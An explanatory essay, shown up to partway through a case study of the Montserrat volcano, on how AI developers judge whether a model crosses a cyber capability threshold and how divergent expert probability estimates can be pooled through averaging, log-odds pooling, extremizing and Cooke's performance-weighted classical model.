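# Combining divergent expert views on whether an AI model crosses a cyber capability threshold

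## What experts are asked about a model's cyber capability

An AI model that writes software well can also find flaws in software, which helps maintainers repair them but can also help attackers break in. Companies that build the strongest models therefore have to judge how much a new model would help an attacker before they release it. They rely partly on tests and, for much of the rest, on experts, who often disagree. Someone then has to combine the experts' views into one verdict, and the choice of method can determine whether the model is released or delayed, even when the views are the same.

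Most large developers write down *capability thresholds* in advance. These are levels of ability that lead to stronger safeguards or restrictions once the developer finds that a model has reached them. A formal finding that a model has or has not reached a threshold is a *threshold determination*. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists capability thresholds in nine developers' policies, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Publishing such a policy is no longer purely voluntary. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released its own compliance framework, it explained that California law requires frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

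What happens after a positive finding depends on the company and the level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two levels, High and the more severe Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that has reached High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls for stronger protection against theft of a model's weights, the trained numbers needed to run a copy, if the model reaches the cyber threshold. Google also requires a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases such a model outside the company.

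A *go or no-go decision* is a choice between releasing a model (go) and holding it back or restricting it (no-go). No-go therefore includes a wide range of restrictions under which people can still use the model. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms. Fable 5.1, for general use, has filters that block potentially harmful cyber work, and on most interfaces an older model answers the requests they block. Mythos 5.1 has looser filters, and only vetted users get direct access to it.

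### The wording of the thresholds

Developers can base a threshold on the computing power used in training, on capability or on risk, and for cyber they usually choose capability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the companies in the table below, compares these options in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Computing power is the easiest to measure, but more of it does not always mean more danger. Risk is what a threshold is meant to limit, but nobody can estimate it reliably. Capability is more closely tied to danger than computing power is, and it is easier to measure than risk.

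The Forum finds that most cyber thresholds are variations on two ideas. One is that the model significantly enables people with little security training to carry out sophisticated attacks. The other is that the model carries out a whole attack autonomously, with no person involved. Two terms also recur in the thresholds. A *zero-day* is a software flaw unknown to those who maintain the software, and a *hardened target* is a system that is fully patched and protected by current security practice.

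The table gives the operative words for six developers. OpenAI's wording comes from its *Frontier Governance Framework*, whose top tier matches the Critical level almost word for word. The entries for Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are as the Forum recorded them in January 2026.

| Developer and level | Operative words | What an expert has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Tier 3 | working zero-day exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention" | How many systems are "many", and how much human set-up counts as intervention |
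| Anthropic, Tier 2 | operations conducted "completely and autonomously", with "novel offensive capability development" | What counts as novel |
| Google, Cyber uplift level 1 | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm at severe scale | How much help is sufficient |
| Amazon | "material uplift" for a "moderately skilled actor" | How much help is material, compared with public tools |
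| Meta, Cyber 1 | automated compromise of a "best-practice-protected corporate-scale environment" | Which practices are best |
| Microsoft, High | "meaningful uplift" for a low-to-medium skilled actor | How much help is meaningful |

Two experts could apply OpenAI's wording to the same result and disagree. If a model broke into three out of ten hardened systems, and in each case a person chose the target and restarted the run once after it stalled, one expert could conclude that the model had clearly crossed the threshold. Another could object that three is not many and that a restart is an intervention.

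Several thresholds depend on whether a model gives "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that developers must use judgement about where such help begins, and that this subjectivity makes companies hard to compare. It also finds little agreement on what counts as "best practice" in security. There is no settled view on which attackers' gains matter most. A model might give a little help to each of thousands of novices, enough in total to put defenders at a disadvantage, or it might enable one group to carry out a single very large attack. The frameworks mostly concentrate on low-skilled attackers and leave out state-backed teams, which may gain less from a model but could do more damage with what they gain.

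Anthropic has gone furthest in admitting that it cannot fix the test in advance. Its voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has no cyber entry in its table of thresholds; the two cyber tiers belong to the separate compliance framework. For the thresholds the policy does contain, Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give much detail about which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed them. It asks instead for a strong overall argument, and concedes that parties may differ a lot over what makes a good risk assessment. That is probably the honest position, but it means the result depends mostly on the people who judge the argument rather than on the document.

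### The evidence experts see

Automated tests come first because they are cheap and repeatable. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into a deliberately flawed program or machine and retrieve a hidden string of text, called the flag. A cyber range is a larger test in which the model must move from machine to machine across a simulated network. The Frontier Model Forum lists weaknesses in both. Developers give their models different tools, so results from two companies are hard to compare. A model may have been trained on a challenge's published solution. Real attackers aren't told that a flag exists, and cyber ranges often have no defenders.

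Other evidence comes closer to real-world conditions. Specialists can work with the model directly and try to get it to produce an exploit, which is known as red-teaming. Researchers can run a controlled trial in which some people attempt an attack task with the model and others attempt it with ordinary tools such as a search engine. This is the only one of these methods that directly measures how much the model helps non-experts. Developers can also test the model, under supervision, on software that people actually use. The tests that Anthropic reports for Mythos 5.1 include one on the web browser Firefox 147 and another, ExploitBench, that records how far the model gets in turning a flaw into a working attack, whereas older tests record only success or failure.

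The rest of the file consists of reports from outside evaluators, which are narrower than a newcomer might expect. METR's contribution to the same system card concerned a different danger, the automation of AI research. It was based on ten business days of access to the model, Anthropic's own scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. METR stated that it was not trying to verify whether the model complied with any particular threshold. An expert who reads such a report still has to work out how the findings apply to the policy's wording.

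All this evidence is more useful for ruling out a capability than for confirming it. OpenAI notes that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has. A model that fails at easy break-ins will surely fail at hard ones, but success at easy ones leaves open whether it can manage the hard ones. Even failures need careful interpretation, because a different team with better tools may get more out of the same model. OpenAI therefore treats the ability it observes in a single round of testing as a lower bound.

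Experts have to rely much more on judgement when a test is saturated, meaning that the strongest models all score near the top. Before that, a low score could rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. But if a model just below the threshold and a model just above it would both score 95% or better, a score of 97% gives an expert no reason to raise or lower her probability that the model has crossed it.

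AI models are quickly outgrowing automated tests of their cyber capability. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that its models' capture-the-flag results rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, relays the account of David Slater, a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, whose AI agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. By late 2025 his team considered those tests "totally saturated". Slater has some interest in that conclusion because his firm earns its money by attacking systems with AI, but OpenAI's figures show the same trend. In the neighbouring field of AI research, Anthropic's recent models passed the best human scores on many of its automated tasks, so the company gave those tasks little further weight and did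 not run them for Mythos 5.1.

Developers do build harder tests, but someone then has to judge how a result on a new test with no track record relates to a threshold written a year earlier. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to consider several abilities together, such as finding zero-days, writing complex malware and attacking a hardened target without help, and to ask whether the model is significantly better at them than other available resources. It adds that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence is enough. Google concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and OpenAI calls its own determination a "holistic judgment".

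Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1, the lower tier, although the model had the strongest overall cyber results of any that Anthropic had released. It added that the model was "getting closer to Tier 2" because it was completing more and more tasks on its own, but said it had not yet shown novel offensive capability. That last finding is a judgement that no score in the card can settle, because it depends on what one counts as novel.

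### The forms an answer can take

A company that consults experts has to decide what kind of answer it wants, and this choice matters more than it seems to.

The simplest question to ask experts is whether the model has crossed the threshold, yes or no. The answers are easy to count, but they do not show how sure each expert is, and they mix an estimate of probability with a judgment about how much risk is acceptable. An expert who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the model has crossed the threshold may answer "no" because that is unlikely, or "yes" because the risk is too high. The person who receives the answer cannot tell which reasoning produced it.

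Asking for a probability removes that ambiguity. An expert who thinks the chance is one in five answers 0.20, and someone else decides whether that risk is acceptable. But the event has to be clearly defined. If the organisers have not said how many systems count as "many", an answer of 0.20 combines uncertainty about the model with uncertainty about what the question means, and two experts may combine them differently.

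Organisers who ask experts for a range must say what kind they want. A range may describe a quantity, as when an expert is 90% sure that the model would break into between 5% and 40% of hardened systems. It may instead describe the expert's uncertainty about her probability estimate, as in "somewhere from 0.05 to 0.30". The first kind is more useful because later tests can show whether the true share fell within the range.

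Experts can also be asked for a written rationale, a paragraph or a few pages on what they saw and why it persuaded them. Rationales can't be averaged, but they are the only form of answer from which a reader could learn that a lone dissenter misread a test or noticed something the others missed.

Some companies also ask whether they can rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, which is different from asking whether it has crossed. OpenAI has treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence of a crossing. In August 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced such a verdict on the company's model Astra, after tests and "expert assessments". By September, OpenAI had found that Astra did reach Critical, according to *OpenAI's Astra Crosses 'Critical' Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*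 (Kovacs, 2026). An expert who puts the chance of a crossing at 0.10 can truthfully say both that the model has probably not crossed and that she cannot rule it out, so she can appear to give opposite answers depending on how the question is worded.

### Five experts and one decision

In an invented example, five experts read the same test results and outside reports on a new model. Each privately gives a probability that the model has crossed the threshold. Their figures are 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.90.

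If the organisers had asked whether the model crosses the threshold, and each expert had answered "yes" only if they thought it more likely than not, four would have said no and one yes. All five might have said no if asked whether they could rule out a crossing, since even the lowest estimate was a one in twenty chance.

Once the experts have given their figures, someone must combine them and then decide what to do. An *aggregation rule* is any procedure, such as a vote or an average, that turns several experts' views into one number or verdict. Deciding what to do requires information that the panel didn't provide. Google's framework keeps the two steps fairly separate. Google first assesses whether a model has reached the threshold. If it has, Google then asks whether the remaining risk is acceptable, considering how widely it will release the model, how well the safeguards work, and whether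 other companies already offer something as capable with weaker protection. A cyber expert may have no special insight into any of these questions.

The decision also depends on how bad each error would be. A *miss* is a finding that the model has not reached the threshold when it has. The developer then releases the model with safeguards too weak for what it can do, which helps attackers. A *false alarm* is a finding that the model has reached the threshold when it has not. Defenders then lose a tool that would have helped them find and repair flaws. Anthropic acknowledges that the filters on Fable 5.1 block some harmless requests.

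A company that weighs these losses sets, explicitly or implicitly, an *action cut-off*, which is the probability of a crossing above which restricting the model has a lower expected loss than releasing it. If a miss would be far worse than a false alarm, the cut-off is low. Two companies could agree on a combined estimate of 0.15 and still act differently. A company with a cut-off of 0.10 would restrict the model, while one with a cut-off of 0.30 would release it.

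Having the company set the cut-off, rather than the experts, has a practical benefit because it helps avoid counting caution twice. An expert who is afraid of missing a crossed threshold may report a probability of 0.30 when she believes it is 0.10. If the company has already set a low cut-off for the same reason, it counts the caution twice, and nobody can see that it has done so. Treating a threshold as crossed when no one can rule it out protects well against misses and is simple to apply under time pressure. But it has a similar drawback, because "crossed" no longer describes what anyone believes about the model.

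The disagreement on the invented panel makes no difference for some cut-offs. Whichever expert it listened to, a company with a cut-off of 0.03 would restrict the model, and one with a cut-off of 0.95 would release it. If the cut-off is between 0.05 and 0.90, the experts fall on different sides of it, and the company needs to work out what the panel as a whole believes, which none of the five can settle alone.

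## Averaging expert estimates with equal weight

The simplest way to combine the invented panel's five probabilities is to average them, which gives 0.27. This is a *linear pool*, a weighted arithmetic mean of the experts' probabilities, here with equal weights. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) calls the equal-weight version the most popular way to combine expert forecasts.

Popularity isn't much of an argument, but there are better ones. Experts err in different directions, and in an average some of those errors cancel. Nobody has to rank colleagues, which is awkward anywhere and worse in a company where the people doing the ranking may want the model released. And if the company commits to equal weights before it sees the answers, it can't decide after a worrying estimate that this particular expert deserved only half a vote. (It can still choose whom to invite, so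 the protection is partial.)

Clemen's (1989) literature review, *Combining forecasts*, concluded that combining forecasts can substantially improve accuracy, and that simple methods often do reasonably well against complex ones. *Combining Probability Distributions From Experts in Risk Analysis* (Clemen and Winkler, 1999) reviewed the methods for a field closer to this one. Risk analysts consult experts because hard data are scarce, and a developer with saturated benchmarks is in much the same position. The next section covers whether tested performance justifies unequal weights.

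### What the mean guarantees

Part of the case for averaging is a theorem with a short proof. Let the experts' probabilities be $p_1, \dots, p_n$, with mean $m$, and let $x$ be 1 if the model has crossed the threshold and 0 if it has not. Split each expert's error into two parts:

$$p_i - x = (p_i - m) + (m - x)$$

Square both sides and average over the experts. The cross term is $2(m-x)$ times the average of $p_i - m$, and that average is zero because $m$ is the mean. Rearranging what remains gives

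$$(m-x)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-x)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-m)^2$$

The squared error of the mean equals the experts' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. Variance is never negative, so the mean's squared error is never larger than the experts' average, whatever the truth turns out to be. On the invented panel, the variance is 0.102. If the model has crossed the threshold, the experts' average squared error is 0.635 and the mean's is 0.533. If it hasn't, the figures are 0.175 and 0.073.

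The mean is guaranteed to beat the average expert, but individual experts can still beat the mean. If the model has not crossed the threshold, four of the five experts are closer to the truth than their mean. If it has, the lone expert's squared error is 0.01, far below the mean's 0.533. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) likewise warns that a single forecast by an AI system can beat the average of its repeated forecasts.

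The identity also doesn't help against a shared mistake. If all five experts trust the same flawed test and answer 0.05, the spread is zero and the mean is as wrong as each of them. Organisers can't fix this by recruiting people with eccentric views, because a wild guess increases both the spread and the average error.

The *Brier score*, used in forecasting research, is the average squared error over many questions. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25.

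### Four formulas on the same panel

With equal weights, the linear pool is $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i$. The *median* is the middle estimate once they are in order (or the average of the middle two, if the number of experts is even). On the panel it is 0.10. A *trimmed mean* drops the $k$ lowest and $k$ highest estimates and averages the rest:

$$\frac{1}{n-2k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{n-k} p_{(i)}$$

Here $p_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th estimate in ascending order. Dropping the panel's lowest and highest estimates leaves 0.10, 0.10 and 0.20, which average 0.13.

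The *logarithmic pool* uses odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. It is the weighted geometric mean of the experts' odds, rescaled to a probability. With equal weights:

$$o = \left(\prod_i \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n}, \qquad p = \frac{o}{1+o}$$

The panel's odds are about 0.053, 0.111, 0.111, 0.25 and 9. Their product is 0.00146, and the fifth root of that is 0.271, which converts to a probability of 0.271 / 1.271 = 0.21. People also call this rule "the geometric mean of odds", or "averaging log odds" because taking logarithms turns the calculation into an ordinary average of log odds. Independent pieces of evidence add up on the log odds scale, so *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets the rule as averaging the experts' evidence.

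The table shows how much the fifth expert matters under each rule.

| Rule | Panel as it stands | Without the fifth expert | Fifth expert says 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Median | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.52 |

In the last column, the mean hardly changes because probabilities cannot exceed 1. Log odds have no upper limit, so each extra nine in an estimate (0.99, 0.999) raises the logarithmic pool further. If one expert answers exactly 1 and nobody answers 0, the pooled probability is 1 whatever the others answer. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), which compares ways of combining AI forecasts, follows that convention for all its rules. A company that uses the logarithmic pool to combine people's estimates should probably set a range for those estimates in advance, such as 0.01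 to 0.99.

### When the lone 0.90 should count

The right formula depends on why the fifth expert said 0.90.

If she misread a log file, or typed 0.90 when she meant 0.09, the median is the best of the four, because it would be the same had she said anything from 0.20 to 1.00. But the median can also stay the same when the concern is justified and more experts come to share it. If the expert at 0.20 also moved to 0.90, the median would still be 0.10, even though two of the five would be nearly certain. The trimmed mean would rise to 0.37 and the linear pool to 0.41.

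Suppose instead that exactly one of the five has the right analysis, the others add nothing to it, and nobody can tell who that one is. Then the linear pool is exactly right, because each expert has a one-in-five chance of being the reliable one, and weighting the five probabilities by those chances gives 0.27. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay against the logarithmic pool, makes this its central argument. The essay also points out that decisions depend on probabilities, not log odds. A company's expected loss from releasing a dangerous model doubles when the probability of a crossing doubles from 0.01 to 0.02, but it hardly changes if a sceptic on the panel says one in a billion instead of one in ten thousand.

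Another of its arguments concerns consistency. Suppose a model must fall below Tier 1, in Tier 1 or in Tier 2, and three experts each give 50% to a different one of these and 25% to each of the others. Averaging the log odds for each tier separately gives 32.5% three times, which adds up to 97.5%. Defenders of the logarithmic pool suggest rescaling the figures to add up to 100%, but then the estimate for Tier 2 depends on whether the organisers also asked about the other tiers, which seems wrong. The linear pool gives a third to each without rescaling.

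Readers of the essay replied with a counterexample. Nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million, and a tenth puts it at one in ten. The mean is about one in 100, and anyone who believed it would buy many tickets. Another reader used the same numbers for a different question, the chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a given genetic sequence. Nine people base their answer of one in 100 million on the length of the sequence. The tenth looks it up and finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, so only the tenth estimate is worth using. A formula that uses only the ten numbers gives the same result in both cases, but a sentence of explanation from the tenth person would be enough to distinguish them.

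The logarithmic pool suits panels where the experts with more evidence give the more extreme answers. In a simulation described in one reply to the essay, experts watched the same process and stopped at random moments, so those who had watched longest tended to hold the most extreme views. Averaging log odds beat averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings. Testing an AI model is somewhat similar, since an expert who has had the model for ten days can usually justify a more extreme estimate than one who has had it for an afternoon.

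*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) makes a related point in favour of logarithmic pooling: very low probabilities noticeably affect a logarithmic pool but barely affect a linear one. If the most sceptical expert on the panel discovers that the test software was giving the model the answers, and lowers their estimate from 0.05 to 0.001, the linear pool falls from 0.27 to 0.26 and the logarithmic pool from 0.21 to 0.11. The larger drop seems the better response to a real discovery, but an expert who simply wants the model released can also write 0.001.

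Experts who have no view cause a smaller problem. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* considers a forecast of about 0.95 in which one run in five has failed. Counting the failed run as 0.5 lowers the mean by about nine percentage points and the average of log odds by about four. A human expert who writes 0.5 to mean "I don't know" distorts the average in the same way, so organisers should let people abstain.

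### Pushing the average away from one half

Suppose five experts each find a different clue that a model has crossed a threshold, and each answers 0.70. All the rules so far return 0.70, yet someone who held all five clues would be surer than that. *Extremizing* corrects for this by moving the pooled probability away from 0.5. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use the formula

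$$t(p) = \frac{p^a}{p^a + (1-p)^a}$$

which is the same as multiplying the log odds by $a$. With $a = 1$ nothing changes, and with $a = 2$ a pooled 0.70 becomes 0.84.

One of their two reasons is that random error pulls the mean towards the middle of the scale. If the best possible estimate is 0.9, an expert can err upwards by at most 0.1 but downwards by as much as 0.9. The median doesn't have this problem, but the other reason applies to both. A sensible expert who knows she is missing information moves her answer towards 0.5. She is right to do so, but the group has more information than she does, so its combined answer should be further from 0.5 than the typical individual's.

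How much bolder the combined estimate should be than the experts' average depends on how much their evidence overlaps. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives a case with no overlap. Two experts start from 0.5, and each finds independent evidence of three to one against, which brings each to 0.25. Together their evidence is nine to one against, so the combined estimate should be 0.10. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) shows that, for two experts, the logarithmic pool gives this answer with $a = 2$, and that the plain pool, with $a = 1$, is exact when both experts are repeating the same evidence.

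A threshold panel is usually much closer to the second situation, because its members read the same file. If all five invented experts had answered 0.10 because the model failed on one cyber range, extremizing would count that single failure several times.

The starting point matters just as much. Suppose the two experts at 0.25 had started from 0.10. Each has then found evidence for a crossing, and the right combined answer is 0.50, but the formula would give an answer below 0.25. This is a serious worry for threshold determinations, because an expert who has watched many models fall short may well start far below 0.5.

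If the five experts on the invented panel had entirely independent evidence, their answers would combine to 0.0015 if they had all started from 0.5, and to 0.995 if they had all started from 0.05. Neither figure is credible, since the experts share most of their evidence, but the five answers alone don't show which starting point is right.

*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) proves that extremizing by a fixed factor can do better than plain averaging. Its adjustment moves the average away from the experts' common starting point rather than from 0.5, and the factor approaches about 1.73 as the panel grows. The proof covers estimates of quantities, so applying it to log odds is an extrapolation. It also assumes, roughly, that each new expert adds less information than the one before, which may not hold for cyber evidence. Suppose the threshold requires a model both to find zero-days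 in hardened targets and to turn a known flaw into a working attack. If one expert has established the first ability and another the second, each might answer 0.20, even though their findings together nearly establish that the model crosses the threshold. Averaging gives 0.20 and extremizing with $a = 2$ gives 0.06, so the only real remedy is for the two experts to share their findings.

### How the formulas do on real forecasts

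Most of the evidence comes from forecasting tournaments, in which many people estimate the probabilities of future events. Baron and colleagues used data from the first year of one tournament, which had 1,973 forecasters and questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. They looked for the value of $a$ that gave the best Brier score on 80 two-option questions.

| Forecasters and rule | Brier score, plain | Brier score, extremized | Best value of $a$ |
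|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts, mean | 0.187 | 0.148 | 2.43 |
| Self-rated experts, median | 0.176 | 0.160 | 1.78 |
| Others, mean | 0.196 | 0.139 | 3.08 |
| Others, median | 0.184 | 0.153 | 2.34 |

The plain median beats the plain mean, but the mean does better once both are extremized, or pushed away from 0.5. Experts' estimates need less extremizing than other people's, presumably because each expert already has more of the available evidence. The gains from extremizing are somewhat overstated, since Baron and colleagues chose the extremizing parameter $a$ on the same questions they used to score it. They also mention later cases in which the best value of $a$ was below 1, probably because the forecasters had been too extreme.

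Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, used forecasts of 69 geopolitical events from more than 1,300 experts. Their rule, which averages the experts' log odds and multiplies the result by a factor to make it more extreme, outperformed the common alternatives. The best factor lay between 1.16 and 3.92, according to *Aggregating forecasts*, an online discussion of the result. On the invented panel, a factor of 1.16 turns the logarithmic pool's 0.21 into 0.18, and a factor of 3.92 turns it into 0.006, so a company could justify almost any decision by choosing a factor within that range.

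Supporters of the geometric mean of odds also cite results from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. On 899 resolved yes-or-no questions, the Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.130 for the geometric mean of odds, 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the mean. Giving recent forecasts more weight lowered the scores to 0.116, 0.121 and 0.122, respectively. This improved the mean's score more than switching to the geometric mean of odds did.

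Critics reasonably reply that the logarithmic pool usually gives more extreme answers than the linear pool, so it will look better whenever a crowd is underconfident, whatever its other merits. The Metaculus data partly support this. When recent forecasts were weighted more heavily and each rule was extremized by the factor that suited it best, averaging log odds scored 0.111 and averaging probabilities scored 0.112. A factor that works on one set of forecasts may also fail on another. Without the extra weight on recent forecasts, extremizing the log odds by 1.5 improved the score from 0.130 to 0.126, but on a slightly smaller set of questions a factor of 2.5 made the score marginally worse. Metaculus forecasters were clearly underconfident in the site's early years and much less so later, so a factor fitted to the early years would have made later forecasts too extreme.

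When forecasts are similar, the formula used to combine them makes little difference. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, combined ten forecasts per question and got Brier scores of 0.1140 with the mean, 0.1142 with the trimmed mean and 0.1138 with the median. A single forecast scored 0.1182, so nearly all the improvement came from combining forecasts, whichever formula was used. With thirty human forecasts per question, *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found that the median generally did better than the mean, as one would expect if some of the forecasts were careless.

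None of these data sets closely resembles a threshold panel. The tournaments had large crowds and questions with clear answers, and researchers could tune an extremizing factor on dozens of past results. A developer has a handful of experts who work from the same file and may never learn who was right. Without a record of the panel's own past estimates, there is no good reason to extremize. The choice between the linear and logarithmic pools is less clear. The logarithmic pool has better tournament scores, but the linear pool seems the safer default for a small panel because no single expert can move it very far and it is easy to explain.

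### An average that no expert believes

The main objection to averaging is that the result can be a position nobody holds. For example, none of the five invented experts thinks the chance that the model crosses the threshold is 0.27, the average of their estimates.

A pooled probability can be useful even if no expert agrees with it, because it is meant to guide a decision and doesn't have to summarize the experts' views. For example, someone who sees one forecast giving a 10% chance of rain and another giving 90%, and doesn't know which to trust, can reasonably pack as if the chance were 50%, although neither forecaster would agree.

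But the objection is right that a single number leaves out how much the experts disagree. A panel on which all five experts answer 0.27 has the same average as the invented panel, so a company with an action cut-off of 0.30 would release the model in both cases if it had to decide today. If it could wait a week, the delay could easily be worthwhile with the divided panel. Checking the fifth expert's reasons might show that she is right, which would move the estimate to about 0.90, or that she made a mistake, which would move it to about 0.11. The unanimous panel has no such disagreement to investigate.

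The problem gets worse when experts give whole distributions. Suppose two experts estimate what share of hardened systems a model could break into. One gives a bell curve centred on 10%, and the other gives an equally narrow one centred on 60%. A linear pool of the two has two humps, which makes the disagreement visible. A logarithmic pool has a single hump centred on 35%, as narrow as the originals, so it looks like confident agreement on a figure that both experts consider very unlikely. The linear pool is therefore clearly better for distributions that barely overlap.

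Averaging makes least sense when experts interpret the threshold's wording differently. Two experts who agree about everything the model did might still give probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 that it crosses the threshold, and the mean of 0.50 would fit neither interpretation. Organisers can catch this only by asking each expert how they interpreted the threshold, preferably before calculating the average.

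## Giving more weight to experts who test well

Equal weights are sensible when nobody knows which experts judge best. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, proposed testing them to find out. In his *classical model*, experts answer *seed questions* from their own field, to which the organisers already know or will soon learn the answers. The better an expert does on these, the more weight her opinion gets on the question that nobody can check.

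In *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, Cooke and Goossens (2008) reviewed 45 panels that used the method, on subjects from crane failures to option prices. They want the people who commission a study to agree on the procedure before they see its result. Anyone who later rejects the result then has to show what was wrong with the procedure.

### From test answers to weights

A seed question might be how many of 100 unpublished hacking challenges an older model solved. The expert gives three figures, say 20, 40 and 60. She thinks there is a 5% chance the true number is 20 or lower, a 50% chance it is 40 or lower, and a 95% chance it is 60 or lower. Statisticians call these figures the 5%, 50% and 95% *quantiles*.

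The three figures divide the scale into four intervals, to which the expert has given probabilities of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. If she judges her own uncertainty well, the true answers to many seed questions should fall into the four intervals in roughly those proportions. Let $p_i$ be the four probabilities, $s_i$ the shares of true answers that actually fell into each interval, and $N$ the number of seed questions. The mismatch is

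$$D = 2N\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

where an empty interval adds nothing. The *calibration score* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by bad luck, have a mismatch at least this large. Analysts read it off a standard statistical curve, the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 is good. A score of 0.001 means that luck alone would produce such a poor record about once in a thousand tests.

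An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, which would be of little use to anyone. The *information score* therefore rewards narrow ones. For each question it is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{r_i}$$

where $r_i$ is the fraction of the whole scale that lies in interval $i$, and the expert's score is the average over all the questions. The analyst normally makes the scale slightly wider than the span of all the experts' answers and the truth. If it simply runs from 0 to 100, the answer 20, 40, 60 scores 0.56, the answer 30, 40, 50 scores 1.15, and the answer 38, 40, 42 scores 2.58.

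An expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score times her information score. The last of those three answers has a range one-tenth as wide as the first, yet its information score is less than five times as high. Calibration scores differ far more, typically by a factor of about 10,000 in a panel of five experts with ten seed questions, according to *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017). Calibration therefore affects the weights much more than information does, so an expert is unlikely to gain weight by being overconfident.

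An expert whose calibration score falls below a cut-off gets no weight. Cooke's theory requires a cut-off but doesn't specify its value, so the analyst tries different values and keeps the one that gives the group's combined answers the highest product of calibration and information on the seed questions. The combined answer is a linear pool with the resulting weights.

Cooke includes the cut-off because it makes the score *proper*, which means that, over many questions, an expert maximises her expected weight only by stating what she really believes. This gives experts a reason to answer the seed questions honestly, but an expert who has earned her weight that way can still distort her estimate for the new model if she can tell that nobody will score it.

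### Three experts take the test

Suppose three members of the invented panel, who gave probabilities of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.90 that the model crosses the threshold, answer ten seed questions. Their information scores are those calculated above.

| Probability of a crossing | True answers in each of the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.79 |
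| 0.10 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.58 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

The third expert gave very narrow ranges, and six of the ten true answers fell outside them. The three probabilities average 0.40 with equal weights and 0.19 with performance weights, or 0.18 if the cut-off removes the third expert.

If the first and third experts had swapped test results, the weighted average would have been 0.73. The weighted average is therefore reliable only if ten questions about other systems can show which expert is right about this one. Ten questions is also a small sample. If one more true answer had fallen just below the first expert's lowest figure instead of just above it, her calibration score would have dropped from 0.83 to 0.31.

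Averaging experts' low, middle and high quantiles separately makes the group look much too sure of itself, though it is easier than combining whole distributions. Colson and Cooke describe a comparison in which a standard test rejected the calibration of such averages in 18 of 33 panels.

### The volcano on Montserrat

The longest-running case comes from the Caribbean, where officials had already seen the harm that both a missed eruption and a false alarm can do. In 1902, as many as 29,000 people died when Mont Pelée erupted on Martinique, partly because the authorities put political priorities first. In 1976, the authorities on Guadeloupe evacuated a large population for several months, but the feared eruption never came. The scientists had quarrelled in public throughout, and volcanology lost much of its credibility.

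*Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment* (Aspinall, 2006) describes how volcanologists then tried Cooke's method in a live crisis. The Soufrière Hills volcano on the island of Montserrat became active in July 1995 after 400 quiet years. In the first weeks, the team hastily wrote a few seed questions. One was about the share of deaths worldwide caused by pyroclastic flows (fast avalanches of hot gas and ash), and another was about the cost of a well-known evacuation. The questions tested judgement about volcanic hazards more than scientific knowledge.

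More than 70 scientists and technicians worked at the observatory over the next decade, and nearly all of them took the test. They estimated the probabilities of events in the coming months, such as a large explosion or a collapse of the lava dome. Analysts used these estimates to simulate how many people might die and how many lives a larger exclusion zone might save. *Performance-based expert judgement* (Aspinall, 2005) also lists "prompt and traceable decisions on public alert levels" among the method's uses.

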